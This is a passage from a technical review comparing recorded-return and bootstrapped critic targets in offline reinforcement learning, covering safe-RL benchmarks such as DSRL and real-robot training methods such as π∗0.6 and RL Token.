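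Their remedy, ESPER, keeps the recorded outcomes but averages them. One network sorts the trajectories into groups, and a second uses the groups to predict what the world will do next. Training changes the groups until they no longer help with that prediction, so that they reflect the controller's behaviour rather than luck. The policy then learns from each group's average return. In the delivery example, ideal groups would correspond to the two routes, with average collision rates of 10 per cent and zero, and a request for zero collisions would select the safe route. The table gives each method's best average score on three games of chance, where the maximum is 1.

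| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an erratic opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives the model's best score as 0.2. In the puzzle, where the result is clearer, increasing the data from 250,000 to five million recorded steps did not improve the Decision Transformer. ESPER did better than CQL on two of the three games without bootstrapping, so averaging recorded outcomes can be enough to separate luck from skill. However, ESPER depends on a good model of how the world responds, and its training is sensitive to the settings.

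Most benchmarks for offline learning don't reveal this problem because they are deterministic or nearly so. An arm working alone in a closed cell may be nearly deterministic too, but traffic and rooms with people in them are not. Anything the robot's sensors miss also affects the policy as chance would.

### Joining parts of different trajectories

Recorded returns can mislead even in a deterministic world. Suppose a robot starts at A, where it can go to junction B or to a dead end. At B, a right turn reaches the goal and earns 1, and a left turn earns nothing. Half of the recordings from A go to B, and all of those turn left. Other recordings start at B and turn right. Together, the recordings cover the whole route from A to the goal, but no single recording follows it.

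Brandfonbrener and colleagues use an example of this form to show that return-conditioned policies cannot in general join trajectories. No recording from A earned a return of 1, so the data do not define what the policy should do there when the target is 1. With a target of 0, the policy goes to B half the time and then turns left, because the target is still 0. A policy conditioned on its whole route, such as the Decision Transformer, can do even worse. Even if the operator changed the target to 1 at B, the data would not define what that policy should do, because no recording came from A and turned right.

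At B, a Monte Carlo critic correctly rates the right turn at 1 and the left turn at 0. At A, every recorded outcome is 0, so the critic rates both choices equally and the robot reaches the goal only half the time. A bootstrapped critic using the Q-learning target first learns that B is worth 1, then passes that value back to the step from A to B. Passing estimates back step by step joins the trajectories, but it also spreads errors.

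In a simulated version with a moving point and a wall, a simple return-conditioned network could join two kinds of trajectory, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. The simple network succeeded by imitating the most common action until the goal was within reach. When the researchers added recordings that led away from the start in another direction, both the simple network and the bootstrapped method TD3+BC failed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls joining trajectories "the central limitation" of the Decision Transformer and covers later variants designed to address it.

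Long tasks make the problem worse because complete good runs are rare. If an operator chooses correctly half the time at each of 20 steps, only about one run in a million is perfect, although every correct action appears in half the recordings. Bootstrapping needs only the separate steps, whereas a return-conditioned policy needs enough complete runs with the requested return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic task of H steps on which the number of recordings such a policy needs grows as 10^(H/2), or ten billion for 20 steps.

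Another task resembled a safety problem. A point had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring in which it lost reward. The dataset held 100 random walks. A walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so its total return was negative. The return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return. When the reward was changed to rise steadily towards the goal, they did well, though not as well as the bootstrapped method IQL.

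On standard benchmarks, which method did better depended on the data. Bootstrapped methods did clearly better in mazes, where the robot had to combine parts of many wandering trajectories. With only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, the Decision Transformer did better than the bootstrapped methods, one of which was highly unstable. With 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task, the bootstrapped methods recovered.

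### When offline reinforcement learning should beat cloning

If the recordings come from an expert, a designer could ignore returns altogether and clone the actions. Kumar, Hong and colleagues compared this with a cautious form of offline reinforcement learning, which subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of actions with little data. They assume that the total return of a run is at most 1, as when a robot either completes its task or does not. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

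cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

where S is the number of states, N the number of recorded steps and H the effective length of the task. C measures how well the data cover the best policy. It is 1 when the recordings match that policy exactly, and it rises when the best policy relies on actions that are rarer in the data.

With perfect expert data, C is 1 and the cloning bound is SH/N. No method can guarantee a better result without further assumptions, because the loss comes entirely from states that the recordings do not contain. But if C is 1.01 and H is 100, the first term for cloning is 0.5, half of the maximum return, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning, by contrast, shrink as N grows.

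Kumar, Hong and colleagues identify three situations that favour offline reinforcement learning over cloning. In the first, the robot starts from positions where the expert seldom started. In the second, the task has only a few critical states, such as a narrow doorway, and many actions are good enough elsewhere. Rewards help the learner recognise those actions, whereas cloning trains it to copy the expert exactly everywhere. This advantage disappears when every state is critical, as along the edge of a cliff. In the third situation, the data are noisy but cover everything the best policy needs. Making the task four times as long then doubles the loss bound for offline reinforcement learning but quadruples it for cloning an expert.

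The table shows success rates on simulated manipulation tasks. "Tuned" means the researchers adjusted CQL by inspecting its value estimates, without running the robot. The noisy data included failed attempts, and every column used the same amount of data.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
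| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Without tuning, CQL was no better than cloning overall. Tuning helped, but changing the data helped more. On the last task, switching from cloning to tuned CQL added 9 percentage points, and switching from expert to noisy data added another 62. The range of situations in the recordings therefore mattered more here than the kind of target. The comparison does not show how well cloning would have done with the noisy data. Collecting such data on a real machine would also mean allowing failed attempts.

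Tuned CQL did not outperform cloning on every task. A robot hand trained by cloning on expert data opened a door in 86.3 per cent of trials, compared with 79.1 per cent for tuned CQL, though the margins of error overlap. In a large maze, cloning succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time and CQL never did.

### Two recent comparisons

The success-probability study compared bootstrapped and Monte Carlo targets directly by training the same network with each. Across all four groups of LIBERO tasks, as in the one group described earlier, bootstrapping did better on most measures but not all. The table gives the average over the four groups, then the results for the group with the longest tasks.

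| Measure | Bootstrapped, average | Monte Carlo, average | Bootstrapped, long tasks | Monte Carlo, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises as a demonstration plays forwards | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Score falls as it plays backwards | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Successes rank above failures | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Error in the final prediction (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

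Bootstrapped targets have their largest advantage over Monte Carlo targets in how closely the score tracks progress. That is useful in a training signal, but a correct probability of success need not rise with progress. If a robot nearly always succeeds from some starting position, its score should be high from the first step. Monte Carlo targets did as well or better on final prediction error in all four groups. The study did not measure whether the probabilities were correct in the middle of a run, when a robot would need them to stop before an accident. It also did not train policies on the Monte Carlo version, so it does not show which kind of target produces a better controller.

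Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, reach the opposite preference on tasks where a robot has to reach a given goal. Any later state in a recording can serve as the goal, so each recording supplies many targets. If every step before the goal costs 1, the recorded return for a goal d steps ahead is simply

−(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is about −9.6 for a goal ten steps away and −63 for one 100 steps away. The critic and a dynamics model both learn these numbers directly. The dynamics model is trained to predict how close the robot will be to the goal rather than what the next state will look like.

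On 17 OGBench datasets with exact positions as input, VPFlow succeeded 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 32.9 per cent for a version of IQL, the strongest of five alternatives. On 13 datasets with camera images, it succeeded 37.6 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for the best alternative. It lost in two of the four groups of image tasks, which were a maze and a set of puzzles.

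Much of this gain comes from searching at run time, when VPFlow predicts the results of many possible actions and picks the most promising. Without the search, its average over all 30 datasets falls from 52.1 to 28.0 per cent, close to the 26 per cent of the best alternative. Hu and Xu did not test the same system with bootstrapped targets in their main experiments, so it is unknown how much the recorded returns contribute.

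Their results also show that a critic trained on recorded targets can still make errors that a search can exploit. VPFlow normally searches only among actions that its policy could produce, and training keeps that policy close to the data. When the researchers let a standard search method try any action, average success fell to 10.0 per cent, well below the result with no search. They attribute this to actions unlike those in the data, for which the critic predicted too much progress even though it had never learned from its own estimates.

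## Which kind of target keeps within safety limits: the benchmark evidence

Most comparisons in the previous two sections measured reward or task success. Researchers who add a limit on safety violations usually test their methods on the DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) benchmark. In its results, policies trained on recorded targets range from very safe to about as unsafe as policies guided by bootstrapped critics, depending on which recordings they learn from. Some newer bootstrapped methods also stay well within the limits.

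### The benchmark and its budgets

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected more than 75,000 trajectories for 38 simulated tasks, with one dataset per task. In the 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks, small robots reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles, or legged and swimming robots move under a speed limit. In the eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks, balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots move down a corridor or around a circle. Leaving the permitted area counts against the safety limit, as does going too fast in the corridor. The other nine are driving tasks in the MetaDrive simulator, where collisions and leaving the road count against the limit.

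The recordings come from reinforcement learning algorithms that were trained in the simulators under a range of cost limits, so each dataset mixes cautious and reckless runs. The reckless runs often earn more reward. The method under test learns only from the recordings.

Liu and colleagues train each method for three budgets (20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere) and run the resulting policies for 20 episodes in each of three repetitions. They divide the average cost by the budget and then average the three ratios, which can hide a violation. In Safety Gymnasium, a policy with a cost of 30 at every budget has ratios of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. These average 0.875, so the policy counts as safe although it exceeds the strictest budget by half.

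### Why a small error in cost matters

A cost critic has to be more accurate than a reward critic, because training compares its estimates with a fixed budget. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) warn that a small underestimate can make a policy unsafe and an overestimate can make it too cautious.

Many methods enforce the budget with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which acts as a price per unit of cost. The policy maximises

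estimated reward − λ × (estimated cost − budget)

Training raises λ while the estimated cost is above the budget and lowers it, but never below zero, while the estimate is under the budget. If the limit restricts the policy, the estimate tends to settle at the budget. With a budget of 10, the true cost is then 13 if the critic underestimates it by 3 and 7 if the critic overestimates it by 3. The latter is safe but probably gives up some reward.

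A larger underestimate can remove the cost penalty entirely. Suppose the policy with the highest reward has a true cost of 30, but the critic estimates it at 9. Training then lowers λ to zero, and the policy ignores cost. An online algorithm would soon measure the real cost by running the policy, but an offline algorithm can't, because it trains only on recorded data.

The critic-based methods on DSRL swing between these extremes. CPQ, which trains its critic to treat unfamiliar actions as unsafe, had a normalized cost of 12.51 on a task where a car presses buttons. On the driving tasks, its average cost was only 0.06, but its average reward was slightly below the minimum used to scale the scores. Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to inaccurate cost estimates.

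### Asking a policy for a cost

The *Constrained Decision Transformer* (CDT) extends the Decision Transformer by adding the cost still to come to its inputs, so an operator can ask for a return of 80 at a cost of at most 10. Its training targets are recorded actions, and it uses no cost critic.

An operator may ask for more reward than the cost limit allows, and the policy then has to give up one of the two. CDT teaches it to give up the reward:

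1. The program picks a cost and a return higher than any recording with that cost achieved.
2. It finds the recording with the highest return among those that cost no more than this.
3. It adds a copy of that recording to the training data, labelled with the impossible request.

CDT also predicts a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action, and training discourages this distribution from becoming too narrow.

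The table shows average results from 2023 on five Bullet Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 10. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to methods that keep the policy close to recorded actions. Both, like CPQ, train their critics on bootstrapped targets. COptiDICE is harder to classify. It estimates how much more or less often the new policy should visit each recorded state and action, using a function that must be consistent from one step to the next. Training therefore relies on the function's own estimates, but not through ordinary temporal-difference targets.

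| Method | Training targets | Reward | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning safe recordings | Recorded | 71.0 | 0.39 |
| CDT | Recorded | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| CDT without the added copies | Recorded | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost input | Recorded | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| BEAR-Lag | Bootstrapped | 59.4 | 1.20 |
| BCQ-Lag | Bootstrapped | 79.5 | 2.67 |
| CPQ | Bootstrapped | 75.9 | 2.84 |
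| COptiDICE | Partly its own estimates | 50.7 | 2.96 |

Recorded targets alone did not keep a policy safe, since methods that used them had both the lowest and the highest cost in the table. The plain transformer exceeded the budget on all five tasks, and on one of them its cost was almost 12 times the budget. A version of CDT that predicted a single action had an even higher cost on that task, 17.53.

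CDT also looked less safe when tested on the larger set of tasks in the full DSRL benchmark. Its average cost was 1.06 in Safety Gymnasium, 1.04 in Bullet Safety Gym and 0.80 in MetaDrive. Liu and colleagues found that it struggled on complex, highly random tasks, where asking for a good outcome can select recordings that were merely lucky.

### The effect of choosing the recordings

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces B2R, a successor to CDT. An operator with a budget of 20 asks CDT for a total cost of 20, but few recordings may have a total close to 20. B2R therefore deletes every recording that exceeds the budget and relabels the rest as if each had started with the whole budget. If a recording's total cost was 5, its cost-to-go originally fell from 5 to 0. After relabelling, it falls from 20 to 15. The actions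 do not change, but the policy can now learn from every safe recording how to respond to a request for 20.

The next table gives the averages for all 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks. The B2R figures come from Su and colleagues, and the others from the DSRL study.

| Method | Training targets | Reward | Normalized cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all recordings | Recorded | 0.46 | 3.03 | 6 |
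| Cloning safe recordings | Recorded | 0.34 | 0.75 | 17 |
| CDT | Recorded | 0.54 | 1.06 | 9 |
| B2R | Recorded | 0.42 | 0.73 | 19 |
| BCQ-Lag | Bootstrapped | 0.50 | 3.29 | 6 |
| BEAR-Lag | Bootstrapped | 0.39 | 2.70 | 4 |
| CPQ | Bootstrapped | 0.27 | 2.79 | 7 |
| COptiDICE | Partly its own estimates | 0.37 | 2.65 | 6 |

Cloning all the recordings was about as unsafe as using a bootstrapped critic, with a cost of 3.03, between those of CPQ and BCQ-Lag. Cloning only the recordings within the budget cut the cost to a quarter of that, although the learning method and the kind of target were the same. A clone reproduces the mixture of behaviour in its data, and DSRL's datasets include many unsafe runs by design. If most of the runs were safe, the two kinds of cloning would have more similar costs.

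Selection lowered average reward from 0.46 to 0.34 in Safety Gymnasium and from 0.42 to 0.18 in the driving tasks. B2R recovered part of the lost reward in Safety Gymnasium at about the same safety cost, and it stayed within the safety limit on 35 of the 38 tasks overall.

Training only on safe recordings does not guarantee a safe policy either. The policy cloned from them exceeded the budget on four of the 21 tasks, once by a factor of more than three, although every trajectory it learned from stayed within the budget. Its own errors can take it into situations that those trajectories do not cover, and a recording that only just met the budget leaves little room for error.

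### A certificate for the training data

To select safe recordings, someone has to know what each one cost. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tested a method that needs less information. It uses comparisons between short clips, where the answer is simply which clip looks safer, and yes-or-no judgments on whether each of 200 recordings exceeded its budget. In the experiments, the benchmark's cost function supplied both. The method has four steps:

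1. A network learns a score for each state, so that the safer clip in a pair tends to have the higher total.
2. Each recording receives the average score of its states.
3. The program uses the 200 judgments to find a cut-off above which few recordings are unsafe.
4. A policy clones the recordings above the cut-off.

The third step is a statistical test, starting with a strict cut-off that keeps only the top 15 per cent of recordings. This group should include about 30 of the 200 judged recordings. If at most four of those 30 were over budget, the program certifies the selection, because a result that good would occur less than 10 per cent of the time if more than a quarter of the selection were unsafe. The program then tries progressively looser cut-offs until one fails. If the strictest cut-off fails, it issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection.

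The certificate covers the training data, not the policy. With the settings used, the procedure has at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the recordings are unsafe. This limit applies across all runs, including those that issue no certificate, so when certificates are rare, much more than 10 per cent of them can be wrong. In repeated draws of the 200 recordings for one walking robot, the procedure issued a certificate less than 1 per cent of the time, and every certificate was wrong.

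The resulting policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 DSRL tasks, the same number as policies cloned from the truly safe recordings. Only four of the 15 tasks received a certificate. In the swimming task, 14.5 per cent of the selected recordings were unsafe, below the limit of 25 per cent, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20.

Further tests suggest that the choice of recordings matters. Policies trained on the same number of randomly chosen recordings were unsafe on 14 of the 15 tasks, and those trained on the recordings with the highest return were unsafe on all 15. CDT, trained on all the recordings, stayed within budget on five. On eight navigation tasks, it exceeded the budget even when Haroon and Fleming set its target cost to a fifth of the permitted amount. When they retrained CDT on certified selections for the four tasks that had them, all 36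 runs stayed within budget. Those four included two of the eight navigation tasks on which lowering the target cost had failed.

### Bootstrapped critics that stay within budget

The evidence so far could suggest that a safe policy should avoid bootstrapping. FISOR is the main counterexample. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, replaced the usual cost critic with one that estimates the worst violation still to come if the robot acts as safely as it can. This is the lasting safety condition from the first section, based on an indicator h that is zero or negative in safe states. For a recorded step from state s to state s′, the critic's target is

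(1 − γ)h(s) + γ × max(h(s), V(s′))

The target is bootstrapped because V(s′) is the model's own estimate, but training uses only recorded actions, as in implicit Q-learning. Training gives more weight to the safest actions in each state, whereas implicit Q-learning favours those with the highest reward.

A reachability critic of this kind can tolerate errors that would make a cost critic unreliable, because the policy uses only the sign of V. Suppose h is −1 in a safe state and 25 in a violation, the values used in FOCAL, a later method based on FISOR. If a violation is unavoidable in n steps, the correct value is 26γⁿ − 1, which is 8.5 for n = 100 and γ = 0.99. If every update fell 0.05 below its target, the errors would add up to about 3.2 over those steps. The estimate would then be 5.3, and the policy would still treat the state as unsafe. A cost critic with the same error of 3.2 could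 estimate a true cost of 13 as 9.8, which is within a budget of 10.

FISOR also tends towards caution. If half the recorded actions in a state lead to a violation (a value of 25) and half avoid one (a value of −1), its standard weighting gives 0.1 × 25 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.6. The critic therefore classes the state as unsafe even though a safe action exists. Wang and Zhang measured this tendency in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. FISOR accepted almost no unsafe states but rejected 5.5 per cent of the safe ones.

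In states the critic classifies as safe, FISOR's policy imitates recorded actions that earn high reward and keep the robot safe. In other states, it imitates recorded actions that reduce the safety violation. When the policy runs, it generates 16 candidate actions, and the program carries out the one the critic rates safest.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCAL, which trains two such critics and uses the more pessimistic estimate. FOCAL also replaces FISOR's diffusion policy with a faster network. It took 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, while FISOR took about 18.

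The table gives average normalized costs from Keswani and colleagues, with average rewards in brackets. They used budgets of 10 for Safety Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, much tighter than those in the DSRL study.

| Tasks | Cloning all recordings | CDT | BCQ-Lag | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from Safety Gymnasium | 7.67 (0.49) | 3.65 (0.61) | 12.58 (0.52) | 0.39 (0.33) | 0.39 (0.47) |
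| Eight from Bullet Safety Gym | 10.58 (0.72) | 2.09 (0.63) | 10.63 (0.71) | 0.10 (0.39) | 0.17 (0.54) |
| Nine from MetaDrive | 3.21 (0.40) | 1.45 (0.25) | 7.48 (0.59) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.70 (0.35) |

FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the cost limit on all 26 tasks. BCQ-Lag also uses bootstrapped critics, but its costs were about 30 to 106 times FISOR's. Bootstrapping therefore cannot by itself explain why the earlier methods were unsafe.

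The quantity the critic estimates appears to matter more. Zheng and colleagues replaced FISOR's reachability value with an ordinary cost value and kept the rest of the method the same. On the eight Bullet tasks, the average cost rose from 0.10 to 1.12 and the average reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03. Estimation error makes an exact cost of zero hard to recognise, so the modified version misjudged large areas as unsafe and became too cautious. It still had high costs on some tasks.

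Neither the FISOR study nor the FOCAL study compares its method with cloning safe recordings, the strongest simple alternative. Wang and Zhang come closer to that comparison with their own method, MoViL, which clones the top fifth by return of the recordings with a safety cost of at most 10, then adds a partly bootstrapped safety check. A classifier first learns which recorded states lead to another safe state. In each later round, a state gets a positive label if the next recorded state passed the previous round, so the labels come partly from the model's own output. As a safeguard, a state followed by k safe steps in the recordings stays on the safe list in round k, whatever the classifier predicts.

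When the check rejects the clone's action, a cost critic picks the one with the lowest estimated cost from ten candidates. On the eight Bullet tasks, the clone alone had an average cost close to the limit of 1. Adding the check reduced the cost to 0.04 but also lowered the reward somewhat. Removing the safeguard based on recordings raised the cost and lowered the reward. The safest version therefore combined recorded actions, recorded evidence of safety and a bootstrapped estimate. Selecting for high return probably made the clone riskier than an ordinary clone of safe recordings, so the check may help an ordinary clone less than this comparison suggests.

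### Other differences between the methods

The methods in these tables differ in much more than their targets, and several of these other differences are large enough to decide the outcome. When Zheng and colleagues replaced FISOR's diffusion policy with a simpler one and kept the same critic, the cost rose above the budget on five of six tasks. FISOR, FOCAL and MoViL also check candidate actions while the policy runs. Plain cloning and CDT do not, so some of the gap in their results may come from this check rather than from training.

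The figures also vary between studies. Cloning all the recordings had an average cost of 3.36 on the Bullet tasks in the DSRL study and 10.58 in the FISOR study. Most of this gap comes from the studies' different budgets. A cost of 3.36 under DSRL's budgets of 10, 20 and 40 corresponds to about 58 violations, which is 11.5 times FISOR's budget of 5.

Differences in budget do not explain every discrepancy between studies. On the easiest roads with dense traffic, Zheng and colleagues report FISOR's violations at 0.25 times their budget of 5, or about 1.3 per episode. Wang and Zhang report 1.26 times their budget of 10, or about 12.6 per episode. The same method on the same task thus had about ten times as many violations in the second study, where it exceeded the budget.

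A robot can also stay within safety limits by doing very little. CPQ stayed within the limit on every driving task in the MoViL study, but its average reward was negative. Comparing the safety of two policies is fair only if they accomplish about the same amount, and few pairs in these tables meet that condition.

The budget applies to a policy's average, so a policy can meet it and still exceed it in many individual episodes. Haroon and Fleming pooled episodes from all 15 tasks and put the chance of exceeding the budget at 22 per cent for their method, 24 per cent for cloning only safe recordings and 63 per cent for cloning all recordings.

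All of these trials, and the training that produced the recordings, took place in simulators. The algorithms that generated the DSRL data, several of which use bootstrapped critics, could therefore violate the safety limits as often as they needed to while learning. A policy cloned from their safe runs benefits from that experience without repeating the violations. For a real robot, someone has to obtain the safe recordings another way.

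### An experiment that would isolate the target

To find out whether recorded targets make a policy safer, a study would have to change the target and keep everything else the same:

1. Choose one dataset, one network design and one budget, and use no safety check at run time.
2. Train one cost critic on recorded costs-to-go and another on one-step bootstrapped targets. Both should estimate the cost of the controller that made the recordings, so that they are estimating the same quantity.
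3. Use each critic in the same procedure to train a policy, with the same reward critic.
4. Repeat the experiment with only the recordings that stayed within budget, and include a plain clone of each dataset.
5. Run every policy in the simulator. Compare the critics' estimates for the recorded controller with its true cost, and report both each policy's average cost and how often it exceeds the budget.

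The fourth step would separate the effect of the target from the effect of selection. A further version could use the bootstrapped critic to evaluate the new policy as it improves, which is impossible with recorded costs alone. Keeping that version separate would show whether any advantage came from better estimates or from the extra rounds of improvement.

The experiment would need about 1,100 episodes per policy, rather than the 60 that most of these studies run, to distinguish reliably between policies that exceed the budget in 20 and 25 per cent of episodes.

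None of the studies above makes this comparison in its main experiments. Haroon and Fleming come closest, with a test on nine tasks. They trained policies by cloning, giving more weight to individual actions that improved a safety score, and varied only the source of the score. One version used the score learned from clip comparisons, another used the exact cost of each step, and a third used the discounted cost-to-go from the recordings. Neither exact score did better than the learned score on any task. On all five speed-limit tasks, the learned score kept the policy within budget, while at least one of the exact scores did not. With exact scores, costs reached 235 on one task and 169 on another, against a budget of 20.

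No version used a bootstrapped critic, so the test cannot show which target is safer, but it does show that using exact recorded costs can produce an unsafe policy. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to weighting actions individually, which breaks up the sequences of actions usually needed to avoid a violation. Cloning complete safe trajectories kept the policy within budget on eight of the same nine tasks.

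## Real robots and vehicles: what they are trained on and what has been measured

The safety benchmarks run entirely in simulators. Most published controllers for real machines are first trained to imitate human demonstrations, and some are then trained further on the robot using a critic. The critic may learn from recorded returns or from bootstrapped targets, and both methods have improved real robots' task performance. It is harder to tell whether either has made the robots safer, because the experiments mostly measure task completion and speed.

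### Cloning is still the default

Most large robot models are now *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). A VLA starts as a network trained on images and text, and is then trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into movement commands, usually in action chunks. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works from December 2022 to October 2026 and describes supervised fine-tuning on the target robot, a form of behaviour cloning, as the default way to adapt a VLA.

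They also compare 22 of the main models in detail. Only seven do something distinctive at this stage. Three of these use variations on supervised fine-tuning, one receives a description of how good each recorded episode was, one uses DAgger, and two, π∗0.6 and the navigation model VLingNav, use reinforcement learning.

Humanoid robots often combine the two approaches because the robot has to stay upright while it works. In LeVERB and WholeBodyVLA, a vision-language model determines what the robot should do, and a separate controller trained by reinforcement learning moves its body. Saying that such a robot "learned from human data" therefore describes only one of its learned parts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, introduced in October and November 2026, instead control robot arms by planning the task and writing control code, according to Kadam and Parsa. Google has not published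 the details.

### A critic that learns from recorded returns

The robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced π∗0.6 in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe its training method, RECAP, which begins with a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each new task, the method then has five steps:

1. The policy clones human demonstrations of the task.
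2. It attempts the task on real robots. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
3. A critic trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
4. A program uses the critic to label each recorded action "positive" or "negative". The policy trains to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input.
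5. When the robot works, the policy always receives the label "positive". Steps 2 to 4 can repeat.

The critic's targets are recorded returns. Each step before the end of an attempt has a reward of −1, so the return-to-go in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. A failed attempt ends with a large penalty. Amin and colleagues call this a Monte Carlo estimator. They consider it less optimal than a critic that can evaluate a new policy from old data, but found it simple and "highly reliable".

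The labels in the fourth step do depend on the critic's estimates. They come from an action's *advantage*, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected:

rewards over the next N steps + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

where V is the critic's estimate and oₜ the observation at step t. Suppose the critic expects 3,000 more steps, and one second later, after 50 steps, it expects 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot got 100 steps closer to finishing in the time of 50. If it drops the shirt it is folding and the estimate rises to 3,400 steps, the advantage is −450. The program labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task. Human corrections always get a positive label, on the assumption that experts correct mistakes well.

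A faulty critic can give an action the wrong label, but the policy still trains only on actions that a person or the robot took. The critic's errors also never enter its own training targets. Amin and colleagues restart both networks from their pretrained versions in every round to avoid drift.

The reward is less reassuring because it depends only on speed and success. A quick movement that knocks the coffee machine can still be labeled positive if the robot finishes early.

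The table compares the model's performance on four tasks after practice with its performance after cloning the demonstrations. Throughput is the number of tasks completed per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Success after practice | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | Above 90% | Up by about half |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 s | Below 90%, with about half as many failures | More than doubled |
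| Make a double espresso | 200 s | Above 90%, with about half as many failures | More than doubled |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | About 90% for folding and for labelling | Doubled |

For the T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, all without human corrections. For the boxes, each of the two rounds had 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round before it doubled. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold one particular T-shirt with the collar facing up, and its success rate reached 97 per cent. One robot also made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

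Fewer failures do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, because running out of time counts as a failure just as spilling the coffee does. Timeouts caused most of the failures with the boxes. The results also do not show whether recorded returns are the best targets for a critic. Amin and colleagues trained the policy in two other ways with the same data, and both gave much lower throughput, but both also relied on a critic trained on recorded returns.

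In *GigaBrain-0.5M*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the same reward and human corrections but also give the policy a prediction of what the cameras will show up to 48 steps ahead, made by a model trained on robot video. They report gains of about 30 per cent over RECAP in laundry folding, box packing and espresso making. The policy still imitates recorded actions, but errors in the predicted images can now affect what the robot does.

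### A critic that bootstraps on a real arm

*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Physical Intelligence, uses bootstrapped targets on a real robot. The method freezes a VLA and compresses its internal signals into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". A small policy and a small critic learn from these numbers while the robot practises. The policy chooses a chunk of ten actions at a time, or 0.2 seconds of movement. The critic learns from ten-step targets, which add the rewards during the chunk to the critic's own discounted estimate for the chunk that the current policy would choose next. The reward is 1 when a person marks the attempt as a success and 0 at every other step, so until the attempt ends, the target consists entirely of the critic's own discounted estimate.

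The method trains only the hardest part of each task, which lasts 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 steps. This limits how much error can accumulate. With ten-step targets, the signal from a success has to pass back through at most about 100 updates. Two methods that chose one action at a time failed to learn to plug in an Ethernet cable.

Xu and colleagues also restrict what the robot can try. The small policy receives the frozen VLA's proposed actions, and training penalises it for departing from them. Random variation in its actions is small, and the critic's target uses the lower of two estimates. An operator decides when the policy takes control and can intervene at any time. Removing the penalty hurt performance more than any other change. Without the VLA's proposals, the policy eventually performed just as well on the Ethernet task but failed significantly more often while learning.

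The robot practised each task 400 to 1,000 times, producing 15 minutes to 5 hours of data, not counting resets. Each task needed 1 to 10 hours of human demonstrations beforehand. Success at driving a small screw rose from 20 to 65 per cent, and the robot became up to three times as fast at the hardest part of a task. Half of its Ethernet cable insertions were faster than every human demonstration. A DAgger-style policy trained on the operators' interventions had similar success on this task but was slower because it copied human movements.

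The new policy was faster partly because it responded differently when it missed the socket. The cloned VLA often backed away, adjusted its position and tried again. The new policy kept pressing and wiggled the connector until it went in, which no demonstrator had done. Xu and colleagues measured success and throughput, not force, so we don't know how hard it pressed. Continuing to press could be dangerous if a finger were in the way.

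### Driving with and without a critic

The clearest evidence that a critic can reduce collisions comes from driving. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study led by the self-driving car company Waymo, combined cloning with reinforcement learning. Their policy maximises

critic's estimated return + a bonus for varied actions + λ × log-probability of the human driver's actions

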